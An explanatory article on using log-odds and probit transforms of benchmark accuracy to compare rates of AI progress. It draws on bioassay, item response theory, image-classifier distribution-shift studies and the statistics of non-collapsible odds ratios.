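# Log-odds transforms of benchmark accuracy for comparing rates of AI progress

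## Accuracy, odds and log-odds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. They usually report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Researchers also compare the scores of models released over several years to estimate how fast AI is improving. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, however, so later models can gain at most 5 points over a model that scores 95%, however much better they are. To avoid this limit, analysts often use the log-odds transform, or logit, which replaces an accuracy p, written as a fraction, with ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They then measure progress as change in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

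### Items, chance level and ceiling

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, normally scored right or wrong. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is scored this way. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the main set has 295 problems, and a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. A model that solved 118 problems would have an accuracy of 40%, or p = 0.40.

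Few benchmarks use the whole range from 0 to 100%. The lower end is the chance level, c, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 25% when each question has four options and close to zero on FrontierMath, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Models can still score below chance. Epoch AI reports such cases on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, where an answer in the wrong format earns nothing even if the chosen option is right.

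The ceiling, u, is the highest accuracy attainable in practice. It falls below 100% when some items have a wrong answer key or no answer. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI rescales old scores on Tiers 1-3, where the error rate was 43%, so that the best attainable score counts as 100%, which implies a raw ceiling of about 57%. Most benchmarks have had no such audit, so *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses the highest score any model has reached as a proxy for the ceiling.

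A gain of the same number of percentage points removes a larger share of the remaining errors when accuracy is already high. A model that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of its predecessor's errors, while one that raises it from 85% to 95% removes two thirds and leaves only 5 points for later models to gain. A chart of accuracy against date must therefore flatten near 100%, even if models keep improving as fast as before.

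Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures saturation with an index that rises towards 1 as the top models become statistically indistinguishable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises that study as finding high or very high saturation in 29 of its 60 widely used benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation.

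### Odds and the logit

The odds of a right answer are p/(1−p). An accuracy of 75% gives odds of 3, or three right answers for every wrong one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

x = ln(p/(1−p))

The inverse turns a logit back into an accuracy:

p = 1/(1+e^−x)

"Logit" is the name of both the function and its unit, so a rise in x from 0 to 1 is a gain of one logit. The table below also gives the probit, a similar alternative. The probit is the point on a normal curve that has a fraction p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

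| Accuracy | Odds | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | −2.33 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | −1.28 |
| 25% | 0.333 | −1.10 | −0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The logit and probit scales are both symmetric around 50% and stretch differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%. The logit stretches them more. Its value is about 1.6 times the probit's at 75% and almost twice at 99%.

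Adding d logits multiplies the odds by e^d, because ln(odds) + d = ln(odds × e^d). Adding one logit therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and adding 0.69 logits doubles them. Starting from 50% accuracy, successive gains of one logit raise accuracy to 73%, 88% and 95%, so the increase shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7.

Converting a gain in percentage points into logits therefore requires knowing the starting accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index for a one-year gain of 48.9 points on GPQA, the larger question set from which GPQA Diamond comes. That gain would be 2.1 logits from a starting accuracy of 25%, but 4.5 logits from 50%.

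The logit, ln(p) − ln(1−p), can be approximated by a single term near either end of the scale. When p is small, the second term almost vanishes and the logit is close to ln(p). At 1%, for example, the logit is −4.60 and ln(p) is −4.61. When p is near 100%, the first term almost vanishes and the logit is close to −ln(1−p), where 1−p is the error rate. A logit gain therefore mainly measures how many times accuracy has doubled at the bottom of the scale, and how many times the error rate has halved at the top. Going from 1 to 2% adds 0.70 logits, and so does going from 98 to 99%. In the middle, both terms contribute, so a move from 50 to 75% halves the error rate but adds 1.10 logits.

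Some studies report how long the error rate takes to halve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates from workers' evaluations of AI output on labour-market tasks that the failure rate halves every 2.19 to 2.76 years. At success rates near 100%, that would be a rise of 0.25 to 0.32 logits a year. The same halving time means a faster rise at lower success rates, because the logit's rate of change equals that of −ln(error) divided by the success rate p. At 50% success, the logit therefore rises twice as fast as it does near 100%.

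How much weight the last few errors deserve depends on the use. Models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy differ by 0.9 percentage points, or 2.3 logits. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers whether "meek" models, built with modest compute, will catch up with frontier models. The same data are consistent with either answer. Meek models will catch up if near-perfect accuracy on a fixed benchmark is enough, but the gap will keep widening if each tenfold cut in the error rate has value.

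### Origins in bioassay

Both transforms come from bioassay, the measurement of a substance's strength by its effect on living things. An experimenter gives batches of insects different doses of a poison and records the share that dies in each batch. A plot of this share against dose is an S-shaped curve, which is hard to fit by hand. The entomologist Chester Bliss introduced the probit in 1934, and Bliss (1935) explained how to turn the curve into a straight line and judge the line's accuracy. Bliss reasoned that each insect has its own tolerance for the poison. If the logarithms of these tolerances are normally distributed, the probit of the death rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the dose.

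The logistic curve, the inverse of the logit, is older than the logit itself. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised it to model population growth and published it between 1838 and 1847. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, introduced it to the analysis of dose and mortality. In *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, Berkson (1944) fitted it to seven published examples and found that it did somewhat better than the normal curve. He coined "logit" on the model of "probit".

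Cramer (2003) recounts in *The origins and development of the logit model* that the logit met resistance when it was new. Critics objected that, unlike the probit, it was not based on a familiar distribution of tolerances. Data could hardly settle the choice, because the two curves almost coincide for proportions between 0.3 and 0.7. The logit's advantage was at first that it was easy to calculate by hand, and later that it was useful in statistical theory. Cramer counts 311 articles in major statistical journals from 1990–94 that mention "logit" and 127 that mention "probit".

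### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch faced a problem closer to that of AI benchmarks. He wanted to know how much pupils had gained from special reading classes, but they had taken different tests before and after. His solution, published in book form in 1960, separates the person from the test. Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, writes the odds of a correct answer as a product of two numbers, the person's ability and the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, or equivalently into a difference between ability and difficulty:

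ln(P/(1−P)) = θ − b

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, and θ is the unobserved ability of the test-taker, which on an AI benchmark is the model. Item difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%, ignoring guessing. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* compares items to measuring sticks of different lengths, held up against a person to see which ones the person is taller than. A person one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and at three logits above the chance is 95%.

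Many applications add a third quantity, discrimination, written a, which says how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The result is the logistic item curve:

P = 1/(1+e^(−a(θ−b)))

On the logit scale this curve is a straight line with slope a. A one-unit gain in ability adds one logit if a = 1 and two logits if a = 2.

When items differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the model's ability. A model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of solving an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and a 50% chance of solving one with a = 0.5 and b = 0, so the first looks harder. For a model with θ = 1, the chances are 73% and 62%, so the first looks easier. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* treats such reversals as a reason to choose items with similar discrimination, so that "harder" means the same thing for everyone.

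Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. They assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The data do not determine the zero or the unit of such a scale. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI chose both so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

### Two benchmarks compared

Suppose that in one year the best score on benchmark A rises from 50% to 70%, while the best score on benchmark B rises from 80% to 92%. Both benchmarks have a chance level near zero and a ceiling near 100%.

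| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% → 70% | 80% → 92% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 12 |
| Odds | 1 → 2.33 | 4 → 11.5 |
| Gain in logits | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Gain in probits | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 60% |

A improved much faster than B in percentage points, but B improved about 25% faster in logits. B's lead is only about 7% under the probit, so its size depends on the choice between two curves that statisticians often treat as interchangeable.

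Which benchmark saw more progress depends on how progress is defined. If it means additional items solved per hundred, A saw more. If it means growth in ability, the answer depends on the link function, the curve that relates ability to accuracy on each benchmark. Equal steps in logits are equal steps in ability only under an assumption about the items. The answer also depends on discrimination, which is how steep the curve is. If accuracy on B followed a logistic curve twice as steep as A's, B's gain of 1.06 logits would correspond to a smaller gain in ability than A's 0.85.

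### Rates of progress

A rate of progress on this scale is the slope of a straight line through the logits. When the horizontal axis is release date, the rate is in logits per year. If the logit rises at a constant rate β, accuracy p follows Verhulst's growth equation and grows at a speed of βp(1−p). At A's pace of 0.85 logits a year, accuracy would go from 50% to 70% in the first year, then to 84% and 93% in the next two. The yearly gains would fall from 20 points to 14 and then to 8, even though the rate in logits stayed constant.

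The horizontal axis can also be the logarithm of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The rate is then in logits per tenfold increase in compute, or per unit of its natural logarithm. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to log compute in this way, and also uses asymmetric versions of the logit.

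*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a simple argument for why such a line might be straight near the ceiling. Suppose a language model produces an answer of T tokens (fragments of text) one at a time, and gets each right independently with probability e^−L, where L is its prediction loss. Accuracy is then e^−LT, and for small LT the error rate is about LT. If loss falls with compute C as L = A·C^−α, with A and α constant, then −ln(error) is about α·ln(C) minus a constant. Near the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 2.3α logits. At low accuracy the approximation fails and the line bends.

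The choice of scale also affects claims that progress has sped up, which some safety policies depend on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the three main AI companies all have thresholds related to an acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's refers to progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research. If a benchmark score rises from 50% to 70% in one year and from 70% to 90% in the next, the rate of progress is constant in percentage points, but in logits it is 1.6 times as high in the second year.

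## When a log-odds gain is an equal step in ability

Suppose a score rises from 50% to 70% in one year and to 90% in the next. The second gain is larger in logits, but it means faster growth in ability only if a logit stands for the same amount of ability at both levels. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Log-odds form an interval scale if all items are equally hard. They can also form one when items vary in difficulty, if the difficulties follow a particular distribution and each model solves exactly the items below its level.

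### Items of equal difficulty

Suppose that all items in a benchmark have the same difficulty b, an assumption known as homogeneous difficulty. Suppose also that they have the same discrimination a, and that a model never gets an answer right by guessing. The logistic item curve then gives a model with ability θ the same chance of success on every item. Apart from luck, accuracy is the average of these chances, so it follows the same curve, and its logit is

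logit(p) = a(θ−b)

A rise of Δ in ability therefore adds aΔ logits, whatever the starting accuracy. Take a benchmark on which the best score rises over five years as follows:

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 90% | 15 | 9 | 2.20 |

The odds triple every year, which raises the logit by ln 3, or 1.10. Under the assumptions above, ability grows by a constant 1.10/a per year, although progress in percentage points seems to speed up and then slow down.

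Researchers can test whether items are equally difficult by counting how often a weaker model solves items that a stronger model fails. If no item is harder than another, the stronger model's failures fall on items at random. A model with 70% accuracy would then solve 70% of the items that a model with 80% accuracy fails, or 14% of all items (0.7 × 0.2).

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured this share for pairs drawn from 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories. The share was below 9% in every pair and below 5% in 76% of pairs. They also cite an earlier finding that two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. ImageNet's items clearly differ in difficulty, and a better model mostly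 solves the items that weaker models solve, plus some harder ones.

### Items that a model always or never solves

The logit can still be a straight line in ability when difficulty varies. Suppose that a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability, and no others. Accuracy is then the share of items with b < θ. Suppose also that the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. If its centre is m and its scale is s, the share of items below θ is

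p = 1/(1+e^(−(θ−m)/s))

and therefore

logit(p) = (θ−m)/s

This is Bliss's argument for the probit, with items replacing insects, difficulties replacing tolerances, ability replacing dose, and a logistic distribution replacing the normal.

The scores in the table again imply equal yearly gains in ability, but for a different reason. The model's ability rises by 1.10s each year. Items are densest around the centre, so a step there takes the model past 25% of them, while an equal step further out takes it past only 15%.

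The crucial assumption is now the shape of the distribution of item difficulties. If difficulties were spread evenly over a range, equal steps in ability would add equal numbers of correct answers, and percentage points would be the right unit within that range. Ho and colleagues start from roughly this picture, supposing that accuracy rises in proportion to capability until a benchmark becomes too easy. They use the logistic curve as a smooth approximation, and they also point out that scores generally follow an S-shaped curve over time and as compute increases.

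The two derivations give the logit different meanings. With items of equal difficulty, one logit is 1/a units of ability, where a reflects how abruptly a model goes from failing such items to solving them. With items that a model always or never solves, one logit is s units, or about 0.55 standard deviations of item difficulty, so its size depends on which items the benchmark's developers chose. If ability rises by 2 units from the centre of the difficulties, accuracy goes from 50% to 88% when s = 1, a gain of two logits, but only to 73% when s = 2, a gain of one. Developers who add very easy and very hard items can therefore lower the measured rate of progress without any change in the models. Ho and colleagues interpret their slopes as reflecting how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies.

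### Comparing image models across datasets

In computer vision, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) used log-odds to combine results from datasets of unequal difficulty. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, they tested 16 networks on 12 datasets to see whether networks that do well on ImageNet also do well on other image tasks. They treated each score as the sum of a network effect and a dataset effect. They argued that raw accuracy doesn't suit such a sum because a gain of one point means something different at 50% than at 99%.

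Their sum has the same form as Rasch's equation, with whole datasets in place of items. It implies that a better network gains the same number of logits on every dataset, which requires all the datasets to have the same discrimination. Kornblith and colleagues assumed this rather than deriving it from the items. On one dataset the score was an average precision, so its logit isn't the log-odds of a correct answer.

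They then correlated each network's ImageNet logit with its average logit on the other datasets. The correlation was 0.99 when they kept the features learned on ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, and 0.96 when they continued training the whole network on the new task. It fell to 0.55 when they trained the same designs from scratch, with 0.86 on the larger datasets and 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples.

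These correlations are weak evidence for the transform. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged only from 71.6% to 80.8%, and the logit stays within 0.02 of a straight line over that range, so the ImageNet axis would have looked almost the same in percentage points. The transform mattered more for averaging across the other datasets, where scores were further apart.

The 0.99 correlation also depended on Kornblith and colleagues training all the networks the same way. With publicly released versions, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Together, these choices changed average accuracy on the other tasks by about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks. Comparisons of released models may have the same problem, because those models rarely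 share a training recipe. Other papers still adopted the method. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022), for example, repeats both the procedure and the reason for it.

### Old and new test sets

Stronger evidence comes from pairs of test sets with similar content. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of reuse had inflated scores on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. They repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. The relationship between old and new accuracy was close to linear, with new accuracy rising by 1.11 points per point of old accuracy on ImageNet and by 1.69 on CIFAR-10.

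Recht and colleagues concluded from these slopes that better models lose less on the new images. That is true in percentage points, but not on every scale. The table compares an older classifier with the best model on CIFAR-10:

| | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Gain in points | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| Gain in logits | 2.34 | 2.06 |
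| Gain in probits | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Progress on the new test set was much faster in percentage points, somewhat slower in logits and equal in probits. Two models are a small sample, but fits to many models also give slopes below 1 in logits. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports slopes of 0.83 for CIFAR-10 and 0.92 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues found that probits gave a straighter line than raw accuracy, and they offered a simple model of why. Each item has a difficulty τ, and each model a skill s. The chance of success is Φ(s−τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the inverse of the probit. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², average accuracy is

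p = Φ((s−μ)/√(σ²+1))

The 1 under the root comes from the randomness in a model's success on a single item, and σ² from the variation between items. The probit of p is therefore a straight line in skill on any such test set. For two test sets, eliminating s gives

probit(p₂) = u·probit(p₁) + v

where u = √(σ₁²+1)/√(σ₂²+1) and v = (μ₁−μ₂)/√(σ₂²+1). The slope u is 1 if difficulty varies equally in both sets, and v reflects the difference in average difficulty.

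With normal curves, this model covers both derivations above. Items of equal difficulty correspond to σ = 0, and as σ grows, the model approaches the case in which each item is clearly within an AI system's ability or beyond it. Combining logistic curves does not give an exact logistic curve, so the logit is only approximately linear in ability when both kinds of variation are present. Recht and colleagues present their model as an illustration and warn against taking it as the true explanation.

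In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and used logit axes. They fitted lines to the 78 models without special robustness training or extra data. The r² was 1.00 for the new ImageNet test set, 0.95 for ObjectNet (a set of objects in varied scenes) and for a set of video frames, and 0.83 for a second video set, whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

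The linear trend did not hold on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because the network ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models with a lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50's 76% scored near chance on it. Above that level, each further percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The selection had removed the images that ResNet-50 could classify, so the difficulty of the remaining images was distributed differently from ImageNet's. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in language, the commonsense test Swag, whose developers also filtered out items that existing models could solve. The best score rose from 59% at publication to 86% two months later. Not all of that 1.5-logit gain can count as general ability, because the items were hard mainly for the older kind of model.

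In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. They converted accuracies to probits because a bounded score can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The linear fit had an R² of 0.995 across 1,060 models on a new CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 across 219 models on a new ImageNet test set, and 0.984 across 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

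Results differed for other pairs of datasets. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital not seen in training. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stayed curved even in probits on datasets where an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right label, though the transform made it straight on datasets without such features.

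### Straight lines and equal units

The transform improved these fits, but raw accuracy was already close to a straight line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* reports an R² of 0.981 for CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for ImageNet without a transform, and 0.996 and 0.995 with probits. It reports that logits fit slightly better still.

Mania and Sra explain near-linearity without assuming any curve between ability and accuracy. Their explanation requires that better models solve nearly everything weaker ones solve, and that the items only the better model solves make up a similar share of both test sets. If better models solve everything weaker ones do and these shares differ by at most 20%, a model with 60% accuracy on the old test set must lie within 4 points of the line joining models with 40% and 80%. On ImageNet, replacing raw accuracy with probits raised the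 R² of a linear fit from 0.988 to 0.998, but two straight segments fitted to raw accuracy reached 0.997. Mania and Sra conclude that the good probit fit may be a coincidence.

If models' logits on two benchmarks fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, accuracy on the two benchmarks follows the same shape of curve, up to a shift and a stretch. Even a perfect line would not establish that logits measure ability in equal units. Suppose four models have true abilities θ of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their logits on benchmark A are 0.3θ², or 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.7. On benchmark B, each model scores one logit lower. The four points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, yet equal steps in ability have added 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 logits. Replacing 0.3θ² with any other increasing function of ability would also give a straight line, because the plot compares the benchmarks only with each other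 and not with ability.

Such a line is still useful for converting gains between the two benchmarks. With a slope of 0.92, a gain of one logit on the old ImageNet test set corresponds to a gain of 0.92 logits on the new one, for both weak and strong models. But we can't use the line to determine whether a logit gained early represents as much progress as one gained later, which we would need to know to claim that progress is accelerating.

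Evidence that equal log-odds gains are equal steps in ability has to come from outside the scores being compared. Ho and colleagues compared models' benchmark logits with the logarithm of their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. A linear fit gave an R² of 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 across 18 benchmarks. This moderate agreement supports treating equal log-odds gains as equal steps in ability only if each doubling of task length is also an equal step.

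The blog post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. On a set of 300 FrontierMath problems, a jump from 30% to 50% is 0.85 logits whether it reflects a real acceleration in mathematical ability or a single new skill that made 60 similar problems solvable. A commenter responds that trends may stay straight even on an axis that was transformed to make past trends straight. That would be enough to forecast scores, but comparing amounts of progress also requires equal units.

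### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 support part of this pattern. Most compare rankings, which can't test the logit because every increasing transform leaves rankings unchanged. Rankings tend to agree when one test is a close copy of another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 34 models on six benchmarks and on paraphrased versions of their questions. Most scores fell on the paraphrased questions, but the rankings largely held. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds consistent rankings between GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and a variant of it, but not between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark.

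*YourBench* (2025) generated new questions for seven subjects of the knowledge test MMLU and ran eight models on the old and new versions. The models' average scores correlated at 0.96 between versions and gave the same ranking. For scores on single subjects, which also reflect how each subject's difficulty changed, the correlation was only 0.38. With eight models and no transform, this test is far less precise than the ImageNet comparisons.

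Benchmarks with different content agree less about how models rank. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compares 276 pairs of benchmarks and finds an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. Identical rankings would have a tau of 1, and at 0.52 about a quarter of model pairs change order between the two benchmarks. When every model first received the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, which means about one pair in eight changed order. In the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues add that, after this training, a single factor accounts for almost all of the variation in scores. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in how well each model's earlier training had prepared it for particular tests.

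Training data matters in a related way for prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared losses on different datasets and tasks and found that pretraining data determines the trend between them, while model size and even large differences in architecture have little effect. By analogy with the wildlife photographs, language models trained on different data may follow different lines, and a single line through all of them would then mix several trends.

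The most direct evidence comes from statistical models fitted to many benchmarks at once. If one ability drove all scores and every benchmark's logit were a linear function of it, a single factor would explain the differences between AI models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses an 84 × 133 matrix of public scores and finds that two factors are needed. Its prediction method works in logits and recovers hidden scores to within 4.6 points. The single-capability model of Ho and colleagues reaches an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its largest errors cluster by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

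Log-odds are therefore a workable common scale for language models, but the fits are much looser than the 0.99 found for image models on paired test sets. Part of the reason may be that an item can depend on more than the ability its benchmark is meant to measure. This is the premise of Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. It tests for age stereotypes, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence given. A gain on such a benchmark may come from better reasoning, less bias or both, and we can't tell which from its size in logits.

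## Benchmarks whose items vary widely in difficulty

On most benchmarks the items differ in difficulty, and a model's chance of solving each one follows a logistic curve in ability. Accuracy is the average of these curves, which have different midpoints, and that average is rarely logistic itself. Its logit usually rises more slowly than ability, and it can speed up, slow down or stall while ability grows at a constant rate. The size of these distortions depends on how widely the difficulties are spread, and their direction depends on the shape of the distribution.

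### The logit of an average

Suppose a benchmark has two items, and a model solves one 99% of the time and the other 50%. The logits of these chances are 4.60 and 0, which average 2.30. But the model's accuracy on the benchmark is 74.5%, which has a logit of only 1.07.

Suppose a better model gains one logit on each item. Its chances of answering correctly are then 99.6% and 73.1%, so accuracy rises to 86.4% and the logit of that accuracy rises to 1.85. This is a gain of 0.77 logits on the benchmark, although each item gained 1. Most of the shortfall comes from the easy item, where one logit adds only 0.6 percentage points because the older model hardly ever failed it.

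Medical statisticians call this property the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, such as patients who received a drug and patients who did not. Its logarithm is the difference between the groups' logits. If a drug multiplies every patient's odds of recovery by the same number, the odds in the whole population rise by a smaller factor, unless all patients had the same odds to begin with. This difference is not a sign of bias. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, calls it well established that adjusting an odds ratio for a risk factor can change it even without confounding, when the groups were comparable from the start.

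A model's gain in overall log-odds can be much smaller than its gain on each item. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, consider a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds of an outcome by 10, in a population whose logits without treatment are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The treatment multiplies the odds for the population as a whole by only about 1.6. On a benchmark with the same spread, a model that gained 2.30 logits on every item would gain 0.47 logits overall, about a fifth as much.

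Daniel and colleagues explain the loss with a curve. Multiplying the odds by 10 turns a chance x into 10x/(1+9x), so 5% becomes 34%, 50% becomes 91%, and 95% becomes 99.5%. The curve is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the new chances is lower than the result of applying the formula to the old average. In their example, the average starts at 50% and rises only to about 61.5%, rather than 91%, because people who started near 0 or 100% hardly moved.

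Differences in percentage points do not have this problem, because the gain in a benchmark's accuracy is always the average of the gains on its items. Ratios avoid it too, since accuracy doubles if the chance of success doubles on every item. This is why the problem is small for logits at the very bottom of the scale. When a model has a small chance of success on every item, logits are close to ln(p), and a gain of one logit on each item adds almost one logit to the benchmark.

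In 1988 the biostatisticians Scott Zeger, Kung-Yee Liang and Paul Albert distinguished two kinds of statistical model for grouped data. A subject-specific, or conditional, model describes how an individual's odds change, while a population-averaged model describes how the odds change in the population as a whole. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* gives a sociological example of the second kind, the odds that children of college graduates complete college compared with the odds for other children. Both effects are real, but they differ in size. For a benchmark, the conditional effect is a model's gain on an item of given difficulty, and the population-averaged effect is the change in the logit of the benchmark's accuracy. The gain in ability equals the conditional effect, but only the population-averaged effect can be calculated from reported scores.

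*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on lists of rules for replacing words in a meaningless text and scored 642,430 replacements. Some requests were harder than others, so the statistical model gives each one a shift in logits, drawn from a normal distribution. Kutomanov warns, as few analyses of language models do, that coefficients for a single request are on a different scale from coefficients for the share of correct replacements over all requests, and converts between them by averaging over the shifts. Because the shifts are spread symmetrically, the number of rules at which GPT-4o mini gets half of the replacements right does not depend on how much requests vary, but the number at which it gets 95% right does. Likewise, if the difficulties of a benchmark's items are spread symmetrically, the date on which its score passes 50% is safer to compare than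 the speed at which the logit of its score rises.

### How much of a gain appears in the score

For logistic items with discrimination 1, there is an exact formula for the loss. As ability θ rises, the chance pᵢ of solving item i grows at a speed of pᵢ(1−pᵢ). The average of these speeds is the speed at which accuracy p grows, and dividing it by p(1−p) converts it to logits. The result simplifies to

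slope of logit(p) = 1 − V/(p(1−p))

Here V is the variance of the chances pᵢ across items. If the model has the same chance of solving every item, as when all items are equally difficult, V is zero and the slope is 1. If the model almost always solves some items and almost never solves the others, V is close to its maximum, p(1−p), and the benchmark's logit hardly changes with ability.

Anyone who can run a model many times on each item can therefore check a benchmark before using it. Suppose a model solves half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Accuracy is 60%, so p(1−p) is 0.24. V is 0.09, so the slope is 0.625, and a small gain in ability would appear in the score at 62.5% of its size. The check needs many runs per item because, with few runs, luck makes the chances look more varied than they are. With a single run, every item scores 0 or 1, so the formula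 gives a slope of zero for any benchmark.

The slope also changes as models improve, because the chances change. If the slope stays roughly constant over the range of scores being compared, the transform distorts only the size of progress within that benchmark, but otherwise it distorts the shape too. Three examples with different distributions of difficulty illustrate both problems. All use logistic items with discrimination 1, no guessing and a ceiling of 100%.

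### Normally distributed difficulties

Suppose that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, measured in logits. No exact formula exists for the average of the item curves, but there is a good approximation. The logistic curve is close to a normal curve whose horizontal axis has been multiplied by c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588. Averaging normal curves over a normal distribution gives another, flatter normal curve, as in the model of Recht and colleagues. Converting back to logits gives

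logit(p) ≈ (θ−m)/√(1+0.346s²)

where 0.346 is c². *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) uses the same formula to turn conditional coefficients into population-averaged ones. The slope is 0.86 when s = 1, 0.65 when s = 2, 0.49 when s = 3 and 0.32 when s = 5.

The table compares a benchmark of identical items with one whose item difficulties have a standard deviation of 3 logits. The accuracies are exact averages, not values from the approximation.

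| Ability above mean difficulty | Accuracy, identical items | Logit | Accuracy, s = 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 72% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 | 87% | 1.94 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6 | 96% | 3.09 |

With the wider spread, the same gain in ability raises the log-odds of accuracy by about half as much. Within the benchmark, equal steps in ability add 0.93, 1.01 and 1.15 logits, so steady progress appears to speed up slightly as the score approaches the ceiling. To reach 95% accuracy, a model needs an ability 2.9 logits above the mean difficulty if all items are equally difficult, and 5.8 logits above it if s = 3.

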